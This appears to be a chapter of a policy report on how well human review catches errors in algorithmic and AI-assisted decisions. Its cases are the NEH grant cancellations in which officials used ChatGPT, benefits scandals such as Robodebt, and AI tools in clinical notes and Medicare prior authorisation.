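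For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and show screeners the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

This is more encouraging than most of the experiments on automation bias, probably because the screeners had other evidence. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the score did not take into account, and they could look at the family's records themselves. A manager who reads only the AI's account of a home visit has neither kind of evidence.

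Screeners also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, the screeners described weighing the whole situation and making allowances for information unavailable to the tool. The smaller gap does not prove that they picked the right children to investigate, and the results on accuracy were more mixed.

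Both studies were possible because the county had kept the tool's scores alongside the screeners' decisions. A council that uses a drafting tool could similarly store each AI draft with the note the social worker approved. It would then know how often social workers change drafts and what they change, and could check a sample of both versions against the audio before the tool deletes it.

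## Funding: grants and public benefits

The call screeners in Allegheny County could usually overrule a score that looked wrong. In April 2025, the acting head of an American funding agency also noticed wrong outputs and objected by email, but other officials overruled him and sent the cancellation notices under his name.

The agency was the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which pays for research, museum exhibits, archives and documentaries. The notices cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the cancellations were unlawful (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her account of how people handled an AI system's answers is unusually detailed because it draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

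### How officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities normally puts grant applications through several rounds of human review. A panel of experts assesses the application, staff recommend a decision, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chairperson, who decides. Chairs have taken the council's advice more than 90% of the time. Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the agency for about two decades, could remember only a couple of awarded grants being cancelled, and the ones he described involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

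In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then went through the grants awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden took office, and rated each one's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had set up in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Both officials were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results into lists, including one called "Craziest Grants".

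The two officials used the staff's spreadsheet as a starting point. They read the short description of each project, the size of the grant and how much of it remained unpaid. They did not open the applications or look at the projects' websites.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

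One project was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste rules. ChatGPT said it was related to DEI because it "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials", and added the tag "#DEI". Another project would have produced the first comprehensive scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome. ChatGPT linked this to DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". An attentive reader with no specialist training could see in a few seconds that neither reason has anything to do with DEI.

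McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and gave reasons to match. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. If nobody defines what counts, almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity.

Fox also had reason to doubt ChatGPT's answers. Staff who knew the agency's work had found no relevant connection in these grants, so each "yes" contradicted their judgment. He could have rechecked those grants. Instead, he copied ChatGPT's reasons into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants for cancellation.

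Nobody told Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling grants, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that if the stated reason showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature with his permission, and sent them from an address outside the agency.

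The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. Officials had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. They cancelled several hundred others without that label, which McMahon said was because the grants had been awarded under Biden. So even if ChatGPT had correctly answered "no" about the Roman laws, the project might well have lost its funding.

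### What each check lacked

On paper, several people stood between ChatGPT's answers and the grantees. Each of them lacked something that a working check needs.

| Apparent check | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| NEH staff who rated the grants | Knowledge of the agency's work | Authority, because DOGE could cancel grants they had cleared |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | Power in practice to spare any grant | Information beyond a short description, expertise, and time |
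| McDonald, the acting chairman | Expertise, and the legal power to act for the agency | Information about where the reasons came from, time, and authority in practice |
| The National Council on the Humanities | Broad knowledge and a legal role in awarding grants | Any part in the cancellations |

The shortage of time was mostly artificial. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that he was getting "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied none and that the claim was a tactic. Twenty days passed between the first meeting and the first notices. If Fox and Cavanaugh had spent eight hours on each of those days doing nothing but reviewing grants, they would have had about 13 minutes for each one on the cancellation lists. That is enough to read a description several times, but probably not to read and assess a full application.

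In most of the experiments on automation bias, reviewers failed because they never suspected the output. McDonald suspected the output he was checking, even though he had only a description and a one-line reason. His check failed at the last step, when he tried to act on his doubts, so training him to spot AI errors would have made little difference.

More careful review by Fox might not have helped much either, because a reviewer who shares the standard behind a bad output will approve it however long he spends on it. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. Fox testified that ChatGPT had been right to mark it as DEI, because the documentary was about the "marginalized" voices of women in the Holocaust.

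Nobody consulted the grantees, who knew the projects best. Their notices did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. One version said their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notification process.

When the grantees sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025, more than eight months after the notices, McMahon ordered the government to search again. It produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of how Fox had used ChatGPT. Without a lawsuit, a scholar whose edition of Roman laws had lost its funding would probably never have known that a chatbot had linked it to DEI.

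### What the court decided

McMahon found the mass cancellation unlawful for three reasons:

- **Free speech.** The government violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it believed they expressed, and because it associated them with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** It violated the equal protection part of the Fifth Amendment by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose grants for cancellation.
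- **Lack of statutory authority.** Congress had given DOGE officials no power to select NEH grants for cancellation or to direct their cancellation.

Two projects about veterans illustrate the equal protection finding. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because recognising their contributions was in line with DEI. It answered "no" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was race. If the officials had tested a few paired cases like these before anyone relied on the answers, they would have seen what their question was selecting for.

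The judgment does not create a general duty to review AI outputs. If Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application in full, used no software and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, they would still have broken the law on all three counts. The grantees also made a claim that was much closer to an accusation of careless review. They argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not decide that claim, because it was unclear whether her court could hear it and winning it would not have given the grantees anything more.

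The ruling is also of limited use against other funders. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private foundation that cancelled grants in this way could face claims under its contracts and perhaps charity or discrimination law, but not under this part of the judgment. In Europe, the AI Act mostly leaves out cultural funding, so an arts organisation that loses a grant because of a bad AI output may have no specific right to a human review.

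### Why "ChatGPT did it" failed

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

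She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented cases in a court filing. She held that once the government adopts AI classifications as part of its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

This was hardly the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Fox could not have predicted what ChatGPT would say about the plastics industry, but he could read the answer, and nothing he had been told justified trusting it blindly.

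A case would be harder if an agency set a lawful criterion, defined it, tested the tool properly and still got outputs that disadvantaged one ethnic group. Under McMahon's reasoning, the agency would probably be responsible for those outputs too. The people affected might still lose, because an unequal effect generally breaches equal protection only if there was also a discriminatory purpose. In the NEH case, the discrimination was explicit in both the search terms and ChatGPT's reasons, some of which Fox defended under oath.

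### The government's case

The government's broadest argument was that voters had elected a new administration, which could pursue its own priorities and had no duty to subsidise speech it disliked. This argument has considerable merit. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to refuse tax-deductible funding for lobbying, for example, and somebody has to decide which books and exhibitions to support. McMahon agreed that an administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But the NEH had already awarded these grants, and Congress had specifically told it to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities. DOGE had treated some of the subjects Congress favoured as grounds for cancellation.

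The government also said it was rewarding merit and cutting waste. Those are legitimate aims, but McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the merits of the projects. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but McMahon did not accept this, given his own email and his inability to explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

The government's argument about which court should hear the case was harder to answer. It said that a grant is in substance a contract, and that contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reverse a decision. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had at least partly accepted this argument in other grant disputes. McMahon replied that those orders concerned the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas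 the grantees in her case relied on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's authority. She reasoned that if she could not hear those claims, no court could.

McMahon may be right, but the law is unsettled. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports an August ruling in a different case about environmental and infrastructure money. The appeals court blocked that freeze but said agencies could not be forced to pay the grants. An appeal against McMahon's judgment would go to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, and her view of her own jurisdiction is probably the part most open to challenge.

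Her order avoids some of this difficulty because it does not require the government to pay anyone immediately. Grantees who want to enforce a right to payment may need to bring another case. The government must, however, withdraw the notices and tell every affected grantee about the ruling. It may not cancel the grants again on the same grounds, or use the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

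Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in stolen antiquities. According to her complaint, the NEH required her to take a year's leave for the project. Her grant was due to run from May 2025 to the end of April 2026, and the judgment came a week after that.

### When claimants have to find the error

The humanities grantees had scholarly associations and lawyers who could force the government to disclose how it had chosen them. People who depend on benefits seldom have such help. Two older scandals, neither involving generative AI, show what can happen when these people have to find the errors themselves.

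Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She earned nothing while on benefits, but the calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appeared to have been overpaid.

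Before Robodebt, officials who noticed a mismatch would typically investigate it themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under the scheme, the government wrote to claimants and left them to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If a claimant did not reply, or her old employer had closed, the government could use the average to calculate a debt. It eventually accepted that debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis. By then it had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against some 430,000 people.

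The arithmetic in each letter was correct, so a clerk who checked only the sums would have approved it. The mistake was to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Anyone who had done casual work could have pointed this out before the first letter was sent. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 on how officials went ahead anyway.

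The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often over small mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Officials applied the rules as all-or-nothing, so a parent could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

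Software was only one cause. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, received no information about why the model had scored them so high.

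That official was in a worse position than McDonald, who was at least given a reason, though a bad one. A reviewer who sees a high score without a reason knows only to be suspicious, and someone who looks hard enough through a family's paperwork will often find a missing document. The parents then had to show that they had done nothing wrong, without knowing what had prompted the suspicion. Many went to court, but until late 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict approach.

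### Where people could step in earlier

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, argue for involving people long before the final approval. They wrote the report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports people who challenge technology-driven benefit cuts.

They explain that much of the debate concerns a person's role in a single decision. An official might accept or change a finished output, use it as one aid to her own judgement, or supply information and leave the decision to the software. They think benefits agencies need broader human involvement, from planning and development through procurement and use until the agency retires the system. In their view, the most effective protection is to ask at the start whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use one if it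 does not.

Applied to the cases above, that approach suggests questions like these:

| Stage | A question someone could have asked | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Is the rule we want to automate lawful and sensible? | Robodebt's averaging; the NEH's DEI criterion |
| Development | Have we defined what the system should look for? | Fox's question to ChatGPT |
| Before first use | Do its answers agree with those of experienced staff, and if not, who is right? | The grants that NEH staff had cleared |
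| In use | Does it select some groups more often, and do successful complaints have a common cause? | The Dutch risk model; Robodebt |
| Retirement | Who can switch it off, and who will correct its past decisions? | All three |

These questions are useful mainly because they don't require anyone to spot a wrong output among hundreds of right ones, which people do badly. One person who asks the planning question and gets an honest answer can prevent a mistake that thousands of case-by-case reviews would miss.

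Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want people who currently receive benefits to have a real say in whether and how an agency uses AI. This is fair, and it is practical because claimants know things about irregular work or shared childcare that a software team may not. But being asked is not enough, since McDonald was asked, in a sense, and two officials ignored his answer. The report's own definition of oversight rightly includes the power to change, suspend or end a system.

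Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies provide dedicated staff, training, suitable software tools, and enough time for reviewers to analyse a decision and overturn it. This costs money, and agencies often buy these systems to save money. They acknowledge the conflict, noting that an agency may have millions of claims to process, but they give no figure for how much review is enough. Before signing a contract, an agency should work out whether the system is still worth buying once the cost of proper review is included.

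The report acknowledges that research does not yet show which forms of oversight work best in benefits offices, or what training reviewers need. It states more confidently that human oversight improves results and limits bias, citing Ben Green's paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. But Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight such policies expect of them. His paper better supports the report's other claim, that agencies should not rely on a person at the end of the process.

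Involving more people at more stages could also make it harder to tell who is responsible (the "problem of many hands"), so an agency would need to name one official for each stage and give that official the power to halt the system.

Final approval by a person can become a reason to worry less about the earlier steps, as a benefits system in Britain shows. Since about 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department says a person always makes the final decision on a flagged request.

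In February 2024 the department compared how the model treated different groups. It found statistically significant disparities, including by age and nationality, according to documents obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and reported by the *Guardian* that December. The department nevertheless saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because its staff make the final decisions.

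Those staff can prevent a wrongful refusal but not the delay, which is a problem because people ask for an advance when they can't manage until their first payment, which usually takes five weeks. Officials who review only flagged requests also can't tell whether the model flags some nationalities too often, because they don't see the requests it let through. Only the department can compare the two groups. It rightly did so, but then relied on the reviewers to contain a problem they could not see.

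## Health: clinicians, note-taking tools and insurers

Rules call for "clinician review" of AI outputs in diagnosis, note-taking and insurance refusals, but the errors a clinician can find differ a great deal between these settings. A doctor who asks an AI system for a diagnosis can examine the patient again. If a tool drafts the note of an appointment, she can compare the draft with what she remembers. A clinician who approves refusals for an insurer has usually never met the patient and works from a file that someone else compiled.

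### Advice on diagnosis and treatment

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. The boards' national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, set out its AI policy in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Under this policy, the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should answer for any harm that occurs.

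Under the policy, a doctor can't ignore an AI recommendation once she has it. If she follows it, she should be ready to give her own reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. If she departs from it, she should write down why and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly.

These demands are slightly heavier for a doctor who disagrees with the AI. Both doctors need a reason, but only the one who disagrees has to write it down, where a lawyer may later read it. This gives a tired doctor a small extra incentive to agree. Boards could remove that incentive by asking for the same short written reason in either case.

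Some tools are too complex for anyone to explain step by step. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) would not ban them, but it expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and to say why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. Her account of how a neural network reached its answer may be little more than a guess, but she can honestly explain her decision to follow or ignore it, because that explanation is about her patient.

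The policy also calls for doctors to know about a tool's design and training data, which they can hardly learn just by using it. It therefore recommends that hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools train the doctors who use them, show them performance reports and review the tools regularly. But the boards have power only over the people they license, so they can't make hospitals or insurers follow this advice. A doctor who neglects her part could lose her licence. Law360 interprets the guidance as leaving doctors responsible even when a hospital or other employer supplied the AI.

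### When the doctor's check replaces the regulator's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a good deal of medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
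- it works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional or gives her recommendations, without replacing her judgement;
- it lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is that the clinician can review the basis of the software's advice. If she can, the FDA does not regulate the software as a device, so her check replaces the regulator's. The FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet this condition by describing in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data.

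The FDA knows that people rely too much on software, especially when they are in a hurry. It says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition for exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. A tool that uses ordinary records to estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack may therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours will not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

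The test depends on how urgent the decision is, not on how much time the doctor has. A family doctor with ten minutes per appointment may have no more time to read about a tool's validation than a colleague in the emergency department. The condition also concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA says that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests, but it does not ask how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. That number would be the most direct evidence that they can review the advice independently.

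Software that gives a single recommendation would normally fail the third condition, but under the 2026 guidance the agency does not intend to enforce its rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Judging whether there is only one appropriate option is part of the doctor's job. The exception may be less of a problem than it seems, because the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were better at resisting a single wrong diagnosis than a list with a wrong diagnosis at the top.

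### Notes that software writes

Many clinics now use *ambient scribes*, which draft notes of appointments much as the council's tool does for home visits. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) says doctors still have a duty to review these notes and warns that they will probably be accountable if an inaccurate one harms a patient. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

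The most detailed public measurement of errors is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, looking for sentences that the transcript did not support and for information that the notes should have included but left out.

| | Fabrications | Omissions |
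|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors that could affect diagnosis or treatment | 84 | 286 |

There were nine times as many omissions as fabrications. The omission percentage is only about twice as high because it is measured against the transcript, which is much longer than the note. Fabrications were more likely to be serious, but there were still more than three times as many serious omissions. A doctor who only rereads the draft is checking for fabrications, the rarer kind of error.

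At these rates, the notes for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would contain about four serious fabrications and 13 serious omissions. Those numbers are probably too high for a current product, because they average 18 experimental set-ups, some of which the researchers later improved on, and come from an older generation of models. But the notes were based on written transcripts, so the figures leave out errors made when software mishears a patient.

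Doctors' own reports are vaguer. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 trial by Lukac and colleagues, 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, either used one of two AI scribes or worked as usual for two months. Those with a scribe said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", though they could report only the ones they had noticed.

Biro and colleagues (2025) directly observed how much doctors change AI drafts, though the drafts were replies to patients' messages rather than clinical notes. They gave 20 primary care doctors AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. The patients were fictional, so the doctors couldn't check the drafts against their memory of an appointment, as a doctor checking her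 own note could.

### What is left of the time saved

In Lukac and colleagues' trial, doctors given one of the scribes cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The other scribe made no significant difference. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of their appointments, which may partly explain the small effect. In a study without a control group, Duggan and colleagues (2025) reported a larger reduction among 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, whose time on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment.

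Such figures already account for the time doctors chose to spend checking drafts, but they don't measure how much time the tool would save if doctors checked thoroughly enough to find most omissions. Two more minutes of checking per appointment would eliminate the Pennsylvania saving, and replaying a fifteen-minute consultation would take far more time than the tool saved.

A hospital that uses the time saved by a note-taking tool to fit in more appointments is relying on quick checks, as some councils are. It could instead check a sample of notes against the recordings and tell doctors which kinds of detail the tool tends to leave out. Doctors could then check those details, such as the medication list, instead of trying to remember everything.

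Patients could do some of this checking too. In the United States they can generally read their notes online soon after an appointment, and they know better than anyone whether they mentioned chest pain. Adding the question "Is anything missing?" to the top of the note would take little effort. Some patients are too ill to read their notes or not used to reading medical English, so this cannot replace the hospital's own sampling.

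### Medicare's pilot in six states

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare has rarely required *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer's approval before a procedure. Since January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model has required either this approval or a review before payment for 13 kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies do the reviews with the help of AI.

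The government has a reasonable motive. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments covered, rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Unnecessary procedures can also hurt patients.

*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, sets out the safeguards. Software may approve a request by itself, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company normally has three days to decide. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss it with a reviewer. CMS audits the decisions and cuts the pay of companies that score badly.

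The companies' own assurances are at least as strong. The head of Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma, told the public radio station KGOU (2026) that a specialised clinician "always, always, always" makes the final call.

Patients and doctors give a rather different account. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, had driven two and a half hours each way every quarter for an injection in his spine. When he arrived in February, his clinic told him he now needed approval, so he went home and came back about a month later. An Arizona doctor recalled requesting an injection in a patient's neck and receiving a refusal on the grounds that the patient was not eligible for procedures in the mid-back. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company refused the spinal procedure on the grounds that the patient did.

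Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details. Humata's head told KFF Health News that he had not heard of any such cases. Nobody outside the companies can tell who is right, since a hurried person can also misread a file. Whoever is right, human review failed in the numbness case, because the clinician who had to check the refusal either made the mistake or missed a software error that one look at the radiologist's notes would have revealed.

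The published rule does not specify what the reviewing clinician must read. She might open the patient's records, or she might see only a summary that includes "numbness present" and reasonably agree that numbness rules out the procedure. Colorado's new law would require a reviewer to consider the primary evidence. A similar clause in the companies' contracts would help patients more than a promise that the reviewer is a clinician.

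### Delays that no clinician has to review

Government letters to the companies support some of the complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the letters through a lawsuit. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) that CMS challenged four of the six companies in the first three months.

| State | What the safeguards promise | What CMS wrote to the company |
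|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | A decision within three days | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | A decision sent to whoever made the request | The company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients |
| Washington | Refusals that follow Medicare's existing criteria | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of denial raised questions |
| Ohio | A working online portal from 5 January | The portal had still not opened by an extended deadline of 5 February |

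The New Jersey company took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews.

None of these delays breaks the rule on clinicians, because a request that sits unanswered for 23 days is not a refusal and no clinician has to look at it. The patient still goes without treatment. The *WISeR Snapshot Report*, from the Office of Senator Cantwell, published a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that used to be complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The report also says that more than 18,600 people in the state used the affected services in 2024.

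The extent of the harm is less certain. Cohen (2026), writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. Hanson observes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. Many of the failures look like those of any rushed computer project. The government announced the scheme in June 2025 and launched it about seven months later, according to KFF Health News.

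How the companies are paid is a more lasting worry. They receive a share of the savings from their reviews, and lose the payment for a case if a claim appeal succeeds. But CMS preserves the right to appeal a denied *claim*, which exists only after the procedure is done. A patient who can't risk the bill never has the procedure, so there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps its payment. Resubmission is the practical remedy, but it depends on a doctor's office having staff to pursue it. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, adds that older patients and rural practices are badly placed to do this work.

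Audits could correct the incentive if they covered enough refusals, including those nobody disputed. CMS could also pay the companies a fixed fee per decision, though that would weaken their incentive to find waste.

The scheme is due to run until the end of 2031, although Congress may stop it sooner. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A month earlier, a House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the bill containing the ban stalled. The temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December.

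### Cigna's 1.2 seconds and California's law

Bulk refusals signed by doctors predate generative AI. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system to compare each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for. Company doctors then signed refusals for the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payments, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

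That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for 300,000 patients. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software and not AI, that it covered mostly low-cost tests, and that patients had already had the treatment, so nobody went without care, though patients might still have had to pay for it. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature was no evidence that anyone had considered the case.

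California responded to practices like this with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The insurer may not base the decision solely on data about groups of patients.

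The law is useful mainly because it requires consideration of the individual patient. Cigna would have satisfied a rule that only required a doctor. The law also mentions delay, which the WISeR rule on clinicians leaves out. But the law sets no minimum review time, and an insurer's records may not show what the reviewer read. To enforce it, a regulator could start by asking for the time between opening a file and refusing the claim.

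### The case against UnitedHealth

Many older Americans get Medicare cover from private insurers, through plans called Medicare Advantage. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care.

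UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that managers had told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the tool projected. If that is right, an employee who met the target had almost no room to use her own judgement, since 1% of a 20-day projection is less than five hours. The dispute over who "made" each decision would then matter less.

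The judge threw out several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on insurance claims. To determine whether the company kept that promise, a court will have to consider what it means for a doctor to decide, even though no AI law applies to the case.

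The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows what evidence that requires. In March, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how the company assessed and paid the staff who made care recommendations. The court did not order the release of the source code, which seems sensible because the staff's targets are probably better evidence than the code of how much freedom they had. The order also mentions a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the tool and the company behind it.

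The allegation about nH Predict is that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). Social media posts often misreport this as a "90% error rate". If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine of them win, the reversal rate is 90%, but we can't be certain from those appeals how many of the other 990 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Even so, an insurer that loses nearly every appeal has good reason to re-examine a sample of the unchallenged refusals.

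No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by doctors, and in August 2026 they opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence against that argument, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). They have until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

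### Whether the clinician should have the final responsibility

There are good reasons to give the treating clinician final responsibility. Human review works best when the reviewer has evidence the AI lacked, and a clinician can get it by asking another question, examining the patient again or noticing that he looks much worse than his test results suggest. Patients also want one identifiable person to answer for their care, and a doctor who could blame the software might check it less carefully.

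Many failures don't show up at the bedside. One example, from *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals across the United States used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested it on patients there and reported in 2021 that it had missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients admitted. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

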